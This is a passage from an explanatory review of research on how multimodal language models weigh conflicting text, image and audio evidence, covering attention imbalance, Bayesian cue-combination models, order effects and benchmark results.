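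Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared ten models' preferences with their average scores on standard visual benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match), and models with higher scores followed the image more often. This doesn't show that favouring the image improves vision, since being newer and larger may explain both. Some models outside the ten break the pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores lower than LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the visual benchmarks but follows the image slightly more often.

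### Contradictions that models fail to report

A model that prefers text could still detect that the image contradicts the text. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether models report such contradictions. They took 500 photographs with questions and paired each photograph with a false description written by GPT-4o. They also made a text-only version, which paired the false description with a true one, and an image-only version, which paired the photograph with a picture generated to match the false description.

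The models reported up to 90% of contradictions between two sources of the same kind, but as few as 3% of those between a text and an image. The two figures may come from different models, but every model tested did much worse when the contradiction crossed modalities.

A general weakness with images doesn't explain this, because the models detected contradictions between two images about as often as between two texts. But the image-only version may have been easier, since a photograph and a generated picture can differ in many respects, and a model could detect that they show different scenes without comparing the detail the question is about.

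The standard prompt only asked the models to answer the question, so a model might have detected a contradiction without reporting it. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan therefore tested two more prompts, one telling the models to report any conflict and the other asking whether the sources would give the same answer. Both prompts improved detection, but the gap between same-modality and cross-modality contradictions remained.

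The researchers found the same pattern with two languages. They wrote contradictory reports of invented news events in English and Chinese, and the models noticed contradictions between two reports in the same language up to five times as often as contradictions between an English report and a Chinese one. Both sources are text, so the problem can't be specific to images. It may arise whenever a model handles one kind of input much better or more often than another.

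### Attention imbalance

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the standard design for language models, moves information between positions in its input. Each layer has many attention heads, small units that copy information from some positions to others. At position t, a head's output is

a_t = W_O Σⱼ wₜⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information the head takes from token j, wₜⱼ is the weight it gives that token, and W_O is a matrix that converts the result into the form the next part of the network uses. The weights add up to 1. Because the output is a sum, the researchers can split it into one part for each source:

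a_t = u_text + u_image

u_text adds up W_O wₜⱼ vⱼ over the tokens of the text, and u_image does the same for the tokens of the image. The length of each vector shows how much that source contributes to the output. Averaged over all heads and layers of LLaVA-NeXT, the text contributed more than the image. In Llama 3, a text-only model, English contributed more than Chinese.

Such an imbalance could survive training on separate text and image examples, because it affects the weights only when both kinds of token are present. Suppose a head gives every text token a raw score of 3 and every image token a raw score of 1. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that depend only on the differences between scores. Two text tokens would get half the weight each, and so would two image tokens. But if one text token competes with one image token, the text token gets e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%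 of the weight.

Ordinary training on pictures is less separate than this, because the question about a picture is itself text, so it must limit the imbalance somewhat. But during this training the model seldom has to choose between a picture and a passage that answers the same question.

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan acknowledge that the average length of these vectors is only a rough measure. A contribution matters only insofar as it changes the parts of the internal state that affect the answer. For example, they argue that layers 11 to 14 of Llama 3, where Chinese contributed more than English, don't affect which report the model relies on. They also don't claim that equal contributions would be best. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, since researchers can dismiss a layer with the opposite imbalance as irrelevant.

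Changing the attention directly provided stronger evidence. The researchers added a constant, ε, to the scores of all tokens from the weaker source and recalculated the weights. In the example above, adding 2 to the image token's score would give each token half the weight. This raised the detection of contradictions between text and images by 18 percentage points, and between languages by up to 43 points.

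Attention therefore has a causal effect on whether these models report a contradiction. However, the 18-point gain was measured with the prompt that asked whether the sources would give the same answer. Every pair in the test conflicted, so a model that had simply become more likely to answer "no" would also have improved. Testing the same change on pairs that agree would show whether this happened.

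The intervention also helped when both sources were of the same kind. Models tended to rely on whichever source came first, and giving the later one more attention improved detection. Attention imbalance thus explains how a model can neglect any source, even when the one it favors isn't text. Giving the image more attention improved LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on two benchmarks of difficult visual questions by only one and two points, so imbalance accounts for little of its difficulty with ordinary visual reasoning.

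### Dominant-modality collapse in the late layers

Wang and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where text begins to dominate. Their fusion model, built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, receives the words, voice and face as separate blocks of tokens, followed by four fusion tokens from which it calculates the sentiment. The researchers can replace any block with placeholders without moving the other tokens, so they can compare the fusion tokens' internal state when the model has all three inputs, only one, or none.

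At each layer ℓ, they average the state over the fusion tokens and calculate

ρ = cos(h_full − h_empty, h_text − h_empty)

h_full is the state with all inputs, h_text the state with only the text, and h_empty the state with none. The cosine is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Replacing h_text with the state for the voice or the face gives the measure for that input.

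Subtracting the empty state matters because the prompt and special tokens dominate the raw states. Suppose the empty state is (10, 0, 0), the text-only state is (10, 1, 0) and the full state is (10, 0, 1). The text and the full input changed the state in unrelated ways, but the cosine between the last two states is 0.99. After the subtraction, it is 0.

Alignment with the text averaged between 0.49 and 0.63 over the first two thirds of the layers, depending on the dataset, and rose to between 0.68 and 0.81 in the last third, while alignment with the face fell. Wang and colleagues call this "dominant-modality collapse", though text isn't the only input that can dominate. When they removed the text from CMU-MOSI, a set of English video clips, the late state aligned much more with the voice (0.93) than with the face (0.38).

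The model's accuracy is consistent with this view. The gap already described for CMU-MOSEI and CH-SIMSv2 appears on all four datasets tested, with the model getting 90% to 98% of the agreeing clips right but only 17% to 59% of the conflicting ones. Without the text, its accuracy on the same conflicting clips rose to between 63% and 87%. Language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters gave similar results, but this range is too narrow to contradict the effect of size on MC².

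Wang and colleagues concede that alignment does not measure causal contribution. Two internal states can point in the same direction because they lead to the same answer, even if different information produced them. If the words and the face both suggest a positive sentiment, a model that used only the face could still reach a state similar to the text-only one. This is a particular problem in the late layers, where the model is close to its answer. When the model follows misleading words, its late state should resemble the text-only state even if the words determined the answer in a much earlier layer. To find that layer, researchers need to change the internal states and check whether the answer changes.

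The alignment also doesn't show that the language model causes the preference for words, because the training data could produce the same preference. Data from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check. The first two columns count training clips in which the words disagreed with the voice or face and one side was right. The last column shows how often the trained model followed the words on test clips where they were misleading.

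| Dataset | Words right, voice or face wrong | Words wrong, voice or face right | Model follows misleading words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI (English) | 675 | 68 | 83 |
| CMU-MOSI (English) | 297 | 55 | 78 |
| CH-SIMS (Chinese) | 99 | 105 | 61 |
| CH-SIMSv2 (Chinese) | 146 | 148 | 41 |

The same language model followed misleading words about twice as often after training on CMU-MOSEI as after training on CH-SIMSv2. In the English training sets, the words were usually right when the inputs disagreed, so relying on them usually worked. In the Chinese sets, the words were right only about half the time, and the model followed them less. Four datasets are too few to show that this explains the difference, especially as the labels for the separate inputs came from small models for the English clips and from people for the Chinese ones. But a text-trained language model that always favoured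 words to the same degree would not produce such different results.

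## The view that models weigh evidence by its reliability

A passage usually states its answer outright, while a model has to work out a picture's answer from shapes and colours. A model that follows the passage may therefore just be following the stronger evidence. On this view, that explains most of the apparent dominance of text. If so, as either the text or the image gets worse, answers should shift gradually towards the other.

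### Cue combination in people

Psychologists had a similar debate about sight and touch. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes a classic experiment in which Rock and Victor had people grasp an object while looking at it through a lens that distorted its size. The participants mostly relied on what they saw, an effect known as "visual capture". Later experiments found that touch could dominate when vision was less reliable, for example when Heller blurred people's view.

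A single rule can explain both results. Ernst and Banks (2002), whose study *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* summarises, asked people to judge an object's width by sight and touch, and added noise to what they saw. As the noise increased, people relied less on sight and more on touch. Their judgments came close to a formula that *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* sets out:

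estimate = w_V × V + w_H × H, where w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²) and w_H = 1 − w_V

V and H are the estimates from vision and touch alone, and σ_V² and σ_H² are their variances, which measure how much each estimate varies from one attempt to the next. If the errors of the two senses are independent and normally distributed, no other unbiased combination of the two estimates is more precise.

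Suppose a person estimates an object's width as 50 mm by sight, with a variance of 1, and 55 mm by touch, with a variance of 4. Sight gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 51 mm. If noise raises the variance of sight to 16, its weight falls to 20% and the combined estimate moves to 54 mm. The same person would seem dominated by sight in the first test and by touch in the second, even though the weighting rule stayed the same.

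People don't always meet this standard. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), 30 people judged weights more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better sense alone, but less precisely than the formula predicts.

### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language models, using the coloured shapes described earlier. They made the images harder by shrinking the target, covering part of it or adding other shapes. They made the text harder by replacing a direct statement of the colour with a chain of clues.

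They measured a model's uncertainty about each source from its answer when it had only that source. If the model gives each possible next token y a probability p(y), the entropy of its answer is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads probability over more tokens. It rose with difficulty in all the models tested, for text and for images. The relative uncertainty of the text compares its entropy, H_T, with that of the image, H_I:

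relative uncertainty = 2(H_T − H_I) / (H_T + H_I)

If the text gives an entropy of 0.4 and the image gives 1.2, the relative uncertainty is −1. A negative value means the model is more certain about the text, and a positive value means it is more certain about the image.

All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as its relative uncertainty rose. They differed in the level of relative uncertainty at which they followed the text half the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this level the balance point and use it to measure a model's inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 is equally likely to follow either source only when the text's entropy is a third of the image's, so it favours the image when it is equally certain about both. The Qwen models had negative balance points, while the LLaVA models had balance points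 near or above zero.

The balance point can reverse a conclusion drawn from the text-following ratio. On these shapes, Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, apparently because more of the images were easier for it than the text. But Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, meaning it kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier. The results on MC² also suggest that Qwen2.5-VL leans more towards the image.

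The measure has some weaknesses. Entropies of 0.004 and 0.012 give a relative uncertainty of −1, although a model with those values is almost certain about both sources. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the items into high and low total entropy, text-following declined in both groups, but the balance points moved slightly, so these points do not measure a completely fixed trait. Entropy also covers every possible token. A model that divides its probability between "red" and "scarlet" can therefore have the same entropy as one that divides it between "red" and "blue", although only the second division matters if the text says "blue".

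### A Bayesian model of conflicting evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman avoid this last problem in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* by comparing only the two conflicting answers. Let a_T be the answer that the text supports and a_I the answer that the image supports. The model's preference when it has both sources is the log-odds

s = log [P(a_T | text, image) / P(a_I | text, image)]

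Log-odds of 0 mean that the two answers are equally likely. The text's answer is more likely when the log-odds are positive, and the image's answer is more likely when they are negative. Log-odds of 1 correspond to a 73% chance of the text's answer, and log-odds of −1 to a 27% chance.

By Bayes' rule, these log-odds equal the log-odds before seeing the evidence plus the strength of the evidence:

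s = log [P(text, image | a_T) / P(text, image | a_I)] + π

π is the prior, the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question. To split the evidence into two parts, Barua and colleagues assume that the model treats the text and the image as independent once the answer is given. The probability of seeing both is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

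s = e_T + e_I + π

e_T and e_I are the evidence from the text and from the image. The researchers cannot observe them directly, but they can run the model with one source at a time. With only the text, the log-odds are s_T = e_T + π, so e_T = s_T − π. In the same way, e_I = s_I − π. Simply adding the two single-source results would count the prior twice.

So far, each source shifts the log-odds by as much in company as it does alone. Barua and colleagues then let a model give too much or too little weight to one kind of input:

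s = β_T e_T + β_I e_I + π

The two weights, β_T and β_I, are constant for a given model and dataset, unlike the weights in the formula for sight and touch, which change when a signal gets noisier. Blurring an image reduces the evidence e_I but does not change its weight β_I, so the weights measure only bias.

Suppose the text evidence is 3, the image evidence is −2, the weights are 0.8 for text and 1.1 for the image, and the prior is 0. The log-odds are then 0.8 × 3 − 1.1 × 2 = 0.2, which gives the text's answer a 55% chance even though the model gives more weight to the image. If the text evidence fell to 2, the log-odds would be −0.6, and the image's answer would be more likely.

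### How well the model predicts

Barua and colleagues tested the weighting model on 2,765 conflicting pairs of passages and images, including scanned documents, everyday photographs and street scenes. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to 32 pixels, and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all, which gave 36 combinations per pair. They ran four vision-language models with roughly three to nine billion parameters. They estimated the weights from the 11 combinations with at most one damaged source, then predicted the models' preferences on new pairs with both sources damaged.

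The table gives R², the share of the variation in the joint log-odds that each rule predicts, averaged over the three datasets:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with both weights set to 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
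| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The most important alternative is the rule of following the more confident source, because it would also shift preference as one source deteriorates. It did much worse than adding the evidence, so the less confident source must also influence the result. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence (the interaction in the last row) barely improved the predictions, which supports the assumption of independence. Freeing the prior's weight and adding a constant raised R² by at most 0.017.

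Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that people can also stop combining two signals when they conclude that the signals come from different things. A vision-language model might likewise treat a passage as describing some other photograph. If this happened often, strongly conflicting sources would combine differently from mildly conflicting ones. In the experiment by Barua and colleagues, a random forest, which is flexible enough to learn such patterns, raised R² by at most 0.015.

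Some of the fit comes from the choice of predictors rather than the rule. The predictors are the model's own preferences between the same two answers, so even a baseline that follows the more confident source reaches an R² of about 0.5. The rule's R² is 0.22 to 0.35 higher than the baseline's, and this difference is better evidence for the rule than the overall fit.

The fitted weights also worked for new kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages so that they remained fluent but supported their answers less and less. The weights fitted to blurred images and garbled text predicted the new results about as well as weights fitted to those results, with R² differing by at most 0.021. This suggests that the weights describe more than how the models respond to blur.

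These results are based on the probabilities that the models assign to two fixed answers. To check whether these probabilities matched what the models would choose, the researchers let the models reason before picking an option, and kept only the items on which swapping the option letters didn't change the answer. The models chose the answer they had given the higher probability 75% to 82% of the time.

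### Stronger text or a bias towards text

On undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, for every model and dataset. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the text only 56% to 68% as much weight as the image. Gemma 3 4B followed the text more often than those two models did, but it weighted text and image about equally on two datasets and gave the text modestly more weight on the third. Barua and colleagues therefore argue that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported largely reflects stronger textual evidence.

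The same calculation explains why one model can favour different inputs on different datasets. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Dataset | Text evidence × weight | Image evidence × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.36 × 0.54 = 2.4 | −3.03 × 0.82 = −2.5 |
| Street scenes | 4.77 × 0.48 = 2.3 | −1.65 × 0.71 = −1.2 |

The text contributed about the same amount on the documents and the street scenes, but the image contributed half as much on the street scenes. The model leaned towards the image on the documents and towards the text on the street scenes. A two-pixel blur on the documents was enough to turn its average preference towards the text, probably because it made small print illegible.

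"Stronger evidence" here means evidence that moves the model more, whether or not it deserves more trust. Given only the image, the models preferred its intended answer on 69% to 91% of items, compared with 92% to 96% given only the text. Some of the failures with images were misreadings, which lower the average image evidence. A language model that is too confident in anything it reads would also produce high text evidence. The effect of language training would then appear as strong evidence in the Bayesian model, and the weights would show no bias towards text. The results therefore rule out a simple preference for text when the sources are combined, at least in Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, but they don't rule out an advantage for language at an earlier stage.

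Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models are rational. Their theory also does not explain why Qwen3.5-4B gives more weight to images while Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives more to text. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two weights were nearly equal.

### Comparing models with an ideal observer

Asking models to estimate a quantity is a stricter test, because the formula for sight and touch then gives the correct weights. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to judge positions, lengths and distances from a figure shown as text, as an image or as both. The more accurate models generally behaved more like Bayesian observers, for example by relying more on the typical values in the task when an image was blurred. But GPT-5 Mini, which read the text versions perfectly, still combined them inefficiently with the images.

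Xie and Alanwar varied the quality of both the image and the text. Each image showed a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The marker was a blob that became wider and noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the marker's position exactly or as a range, which also widened over six levels. On conflict trials, the two sources disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers used each model's errors when it had only one source to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the image if it read it equally well. They then compared this with the weight the model gave it.

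In all six models, the weight on the image rose when it should have, but not by enough. For every 0.10 rise in the ideal weight, the actual weight rose by 0.08 in Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.07 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 0.01 in Phi-4-multimodal. These figures depend on how the ideal observer interprets a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". If it treats the middle as more likely than the ends, the two Qwen models are almost ideal.

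The individual answers look less like weighing, because between 39% and 78% of them, depending on the model, were exactly the middle of the range given in the sentence. Suppose the image shows 0.60 and the text suggests 0.50. A model that answers 0.50 on 70% of trials and 0.60 on the other 30% has an average answer of 0.53, which implies a weight of 0.3 on the image, even though no single answer combines the two sources. A smooth change in the average can therefore come from a model that copies the text on some trials and reads the image on others, in proportions that change with the quality of the sources.

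This does not contradict the finding that models add evidence, because Barua and colleagues measured the probabilities for each item rather than averages over many answers. But it limits the comparison with people, whose estimates of an object's width usually fall between the width they see and the width they feel.

When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, the models read the images much less accurately. An ideal observer would still have given the image a weight of 0.02 to 0.20. Five models gave it a weight of 0.00 to 0.07, so they almost ignored it.

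### Robots that ignore a clear instruction

Xie and Alanwar found a case that counts against this view, because reliability did not predict when a model followed a clear source. They tested two robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In one part of LIBERO, a single scene allows ten different tasks, so a policy needs the instruction to identify the right one. In another part, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout alone identifies the task during training. The researchers kept the scene the same and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there.

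The policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the swapped instruction 97% of the time when the scene allowed ten tasks, but at most 1% of the time when the layout had identified the task in training. In the second case, it almost always carried out the scene's usual task. The instructions were equally clear in both cases. A single policy trained on all the tasks gave nearly the same results, 98% and 0%, so the difference does not come from comparing separately trained policies.

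A rule based on reliability would have given some weight to the instruction, because it was always right in training. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction when it gave no information beyond the layout, which fits the view that shortcuts come from the training data. The second policy, π0.5, only partly ignored it. When the layout and the instruction conflicted, π0.5 carried out the instructed task in 28% of attempts, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%.

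Xie and Alanwar then tried to create this kind of neglect. They returned to the scene with ten tasks and further trained a policy on images with a small coloured square in the corner, using a different colour for each task. The square identified the task perfectly, so the policy could have stopped using the instruction, but it still carried out 92% of the swapped instructions when the square indicated the scene's original task. A policy trained without squares carried out 93%. The original model could already use instructions, so its errors probably provided little training signal for learning the squares. Peng and colleagues' account of the shared error signal predicts this result and implies that a redundant cue needs some initial advantage before it can displace another.

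### Image clarity against the prior

The reliability account should apply to a model's stored knowledge as well as to the text it is given. If a model has learned that bananas are yellow, a faded picture of a purple banana should change its answer less than a vivid picture would.

Xie and Alanwar tested this view with recoloured photographs. They marked one object in each photograph with a box and asked for its colour twice, once naming the object (a banana, for example) and once calling it only "the object". Naming the object should bring in the model's prior about its usual colour. It reduced the probability of the colour shown by 6% to 12% in five of the six models. After the researchers drained most of the colour from the photographs, the reduction was 10% to 36%. The prior therefore had more influence when the visual evidence was weaker, although the models still reported the colour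 shown in 64% to 79% of the photographs before the colour was drained.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested the same idea on eleven open models with the implausible scenes from WHOOPS-AHA. They fitted an additive model of the probability that the image's answer beats the prior's:

log-odds(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

τ is the clarity of the image. For a blur of σ pixels, it is 1 / (1 + σ²), so a sharp image has a clarity of 1. Here π is the strength of the prior, measured by how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without the image, relative to the average item. The weights a and b show how much clarity and the prior matter, and c is a constant.

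For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. The image wins on 73% of its undamaged items, a log-odds of about 1. A blur of eight pixels lowers log τ by 4.2 and the log-odds by 1.3, so the image should win about 43% of the time. Increasing the prior by one unit lowers the log-odds by another 0.22, to about 38%.

Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models; in Gemma 3 12B, the effect of the prior was uncertain. The two effects were additive, with no detectable interaction in nearly every test. In models tested at a fixed image size, the strongest blur reduced how often answers followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Vankadaru and DuTell also changed the prior directly, by adding words before the sentence the model had to complete. The answers of the three LLaVA models moved in the predicted direction, so differences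 in item difficulty do not fully explain the prior's effect.

They ran a smaller version of the experiment on three frontier models:

| Model | Image wins, sharp (%) | Image wins, blurred by 8 pixels (%) | Weight on clarity (95% interval) | Weight on the prior (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 76 | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92 | 84 | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.20) |
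| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 91 | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.26) |

Clarity mattered in all three models, although they followed the image more often than the open models did. The evidence that the prior mattered is weaker. The intervals for its weight include zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and the researchers had to use prior strengths measured in the open models because the companies' interfaces did not return a usable measure. Gemini did return some probabilities, and when the researchers used its own prior, the estimated weight was −0.05 and the interval again included zero.

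Even in the open models, clarity and the prior were poor predictors of individual answers. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of variation for binary outcomes. Given one item where the answer followed the image and one where it followed the prior, the additive model ranked them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why one model fits well and the other explains little

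The R² of 0.69 to 0.86 and the figure of 3% to 10% are not directly comparable, because Barua and colleagues predict a continuous preference, while Vankadaru and DuTell predict which answer wins. A large effect can explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome. For example, if the image wins on 60% of items with a strong prior and on 90% of an equal number of items with a weak one, knowing the strength of the prior explains only 11% of the deviance, because the outcome within each group is still uncertain.

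The predictors differ even more. Barua and colleagues first show the model each damaged image on its own and measure how far it moves the answer, which captures everything that affects how well the model reads that image, such as the size of the relevant object or an unusual camera angle. Vankadaru and DuTell know only how much they blurred the image, which is the same for a large eagle in the foreground and a tiny one in the distance. Barua and colleagues therefore show how two readings combine once they are known, while Vankadaru and DuTell show that blur and the strength of the prior poorly predict the reading of a particular image.

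Using the Bayesian model's predictors in a knowledge conflict would be circular. Such a test has no passage, so the run with only the image is the result the researchers want to predict. They would need a separate measure of how strongly the image supports its answer.

Xie and Alanwar tried comparing models with an ideal observer. They took the prior from each model's answer to "What color is a banana?" and the visual evidence from its answer about the unnamed object in the photograph, then combined the two by Bayes' rule. To check the method, they applied it to objects with no usual colour, such as cars and umbrellas, for which the prior should make no difference. The predicted probabilities were wrong by as much as 0.32, so they abandoned the comparison for these photographs.

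## The view that models have no fixed preference

The reliability account assumes that each model has a stable way of weighing its inputs. According to the fourth account, "modality preference" is a product of the test, and a different dataset, image format or order of inputs would give a different preference. Some earlier results fit this view. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B had very different text-following ratios on two tests that both used everyday photographs.

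Lee, Yoon and Kim make the most detailed case for this view in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They conclude that when text and image conflict, which one a model prefers is "essentially arbitrary".

### The same passage as text and as an image

Most conflict tests compare a photograph with a passage, so the two inputs differ in content as well as form. Lee, Yoon and Kim instead gave models the same passage either as ordinary text or as an image of black text on a white background. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and open models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families.

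The passages came from two datasets. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a separate passage to support each answer. NQ-SWAP takes real passages and replaces only the answer, for example with another person's name.

The researchers first asked each model every question five times without a passage, as multiple choice with a "none of the above" option, and kept a question only if all five answers agreed. This left between 589 and 4,049 of ConflictQA's 9,544 questions, depending on the model, so the models answered different sets of questions. They then gave the model a passage that supported a different answer, which was the true passage if the model's own answer was false.

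Each model answered three times with the passage, and an item counted as following the passage only if all three answers agreed with it. If F(image) and F(text) are the shares of items on which the model followed each form, the normalised image-over-text gap is

G = 100 × [F(image) − F(text)] / [F(image) + F(text)]

On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage about 53.3% of the time when it was presented as an image and 21.3% when it was presented as text. Its gap is 100 × 32.0 / 74.6, or about 43. Dividing by the sum of the two rates allows comparison between models that follow passages at different rates, but it also magnifies small differences between low rates, so rates of 4% and 2% would give a gap of about 33.

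Nine of the 13 models favoured the image form on each dataset, usually by a small margin. On ConflictQA, only the three commercial models had positive gaps above 5. InternVL3-38B's gap of 0.5 came from about six answers out of 740. GPT-4o favoured the image on ConflictQA (9.8) and the text on NQ-SWAP (−14.7), while both LLaVA models favoured the text on both.

Three of the open models could transcribe the pictures almost perfectly, so illegible text doesn't explain the differences. The way a model prepares an image can have a large effect. When Lee, Yoon and Kim cut up and resized Qwen2.5-VL's pictures the way LLaVA does, without changing the model's weights, Qwen's gap on NQ-SWAP fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Resizing LLaVA's pictures the way Qwen does had little effect.

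The form of a passage also affected how well models did on a more practical task, finding the one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones. When the useful passage was in the middle, giving it as an image instead of text raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. But all the irrelevant passages were text, so the image may have helped simply because it stood out.

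### When the two forms disagree

In a second experiment, each model received two passages, one as text and one as an image. The passages supported different wrong answers to a question that the model could answer correctly without them. Each passage appeared in both forms, so a more persuasive passage could not favour one modality overall. The researchers also tested both orders of text and image, and always put the question last.

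The gap uses the same formula, but both rates now come from the same prompts. A positive gap means that the model followed the image more often:

| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-SWAP, image first | NQ-SWAP, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 4.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | −19.1 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.2 | 79.3 | −55.5 | 10.9 |
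| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | 58.8 | −47.3 | 21.6 |
| OmniVinci | −64.7 | 86.6 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 | −31.4 | −43.3 |

Swapping the order reversed the sign of the gap in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in 6 of the 13 on NQ-SWAP. The NQ-SWAP count may be 7, because the paper gives one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results with opposite signs in two places.

An average can also hide reversals. OmniVinci's gap on NQ-SWAP was close to zero in both orders, but swapping the order of the passages changed which one the model followed on 34% of items, so about as many answers must have moved towards the image as towards the text.

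Still, "arbitrary" is too strong a word for most of these results. In 12 of the 14 reversals, the model favoured whichever passage came later, which is a regular effect of position. Four models also favoured the same form in all six comparisons (one with single passages and two with conflicting passages on each dataset). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured the image, and the two LLaVA models favoured the text. Swapping the order of the passages changed at most about 1% of the LLaVA models' answers. Their preference for text agrees with the balance points that Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured, which were closer to text for LLaVA models than for Qwen models.

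The gaps were usually larger on ConflictQA. Lee, Yoon and Kim suggest that modality matters more when the sources differ more in content. When the answers are hidden, 98% of the paired passages in NQ-SWAP are identical, compared with none in ConflictQA. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

### Moving only the evidence

An experiment on the order of evidence can mislead if something else moves along with the evidence. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of an attached image or recording and a description that contradicted it. The prompt always began by telling the model to answer from the attachment, and always ended with the question and two options.

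The researchers tested three vision models on two sets of 240 natural images and three speech models on two sets of 240 recordings. Given only the image or recording, the models were right 88% to 99% of the time. The researchers ran every prompt in two versions, with the option labels swapped between them.

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed the attachment more often when the attachment came last, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. On one dataset, Idefics3 followed the image 66.9% of the time when the image came first and 95.0% when it came last. The vision models still showed most or all of this effect when told to trust the image if the two sources conflicted.

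A general tendency to follow the later source may contribute, but it doesn't fully explain the result. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the image with a correct description, moving that description last changed accuracy by −11 to +56 points.

Swapping the order changed which source the model usually followed in only three of the 12 combinations. In six, the model followed the misleading text more often than the attachment in both orders, and in the other three it followed the attachment more often in both. Those last three were the three vision models on the same dataset, so the choice of dataset mattered as well.

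The experiment may also explain why Deng and colleagues found the opposite effect in Phi3.5, which followed the text more when the image came last. In their prompts, the task instructions and a warning about errors moved with the text. Using that design with another model, Li, Wang and colleagues also found that putting the image last reduced the share of answers it influenced from 42.6% to 28.9%. When they kept the instructions in one place, removed the warning and offered two options, putting the image last raised that share from 14.9% to 32.6%.

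These two runs differ in more than the position of the instructions. A closer comparison kept the warning and always placed it and the instructions before both sources. The effect of putting the image last changed from −28.6 to +9.5 points. This suggests that the placement of the instructions caused the reversal, but the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and it used only 20 examples.

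Models can also keep a preference when the order of the inputs changes, if the inputs give instructions instead of evidence. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models two harmless but incompatible instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE", one as text and one in an image. The models almost always obeyed either kind of instruction when it came alone. When the two conflicted, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image, counting both orders together. Developers train models to obey typed requests, so this result may reveal little about how the models treat evidence, but it shows that a preference for one modality can be consistent across models.

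### Rendered text is not a photograph

One reply to Lee, Yoon and Kim is that a picture of a passage is an unusual image because the answer is written in it. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting text and doesn't require the model to interpret a scene.

*Tri-PvP* shows that the difference matters. In its conflicts between an image, a recording and a text, the image is either a photograph or a picture of a written sentence. The researchers tried all six orders on two models. These are the shares of answers that followed only the image when the recording was a spoken statement (in %):

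| Model and type of image | Image first | Image in the middle | Image last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, photograph | 49.4 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, written sentence | 12.2 | 15.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, photograph | 55.1 | 50.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, written sentence | 75.9 | 17.4 | 46.1 |

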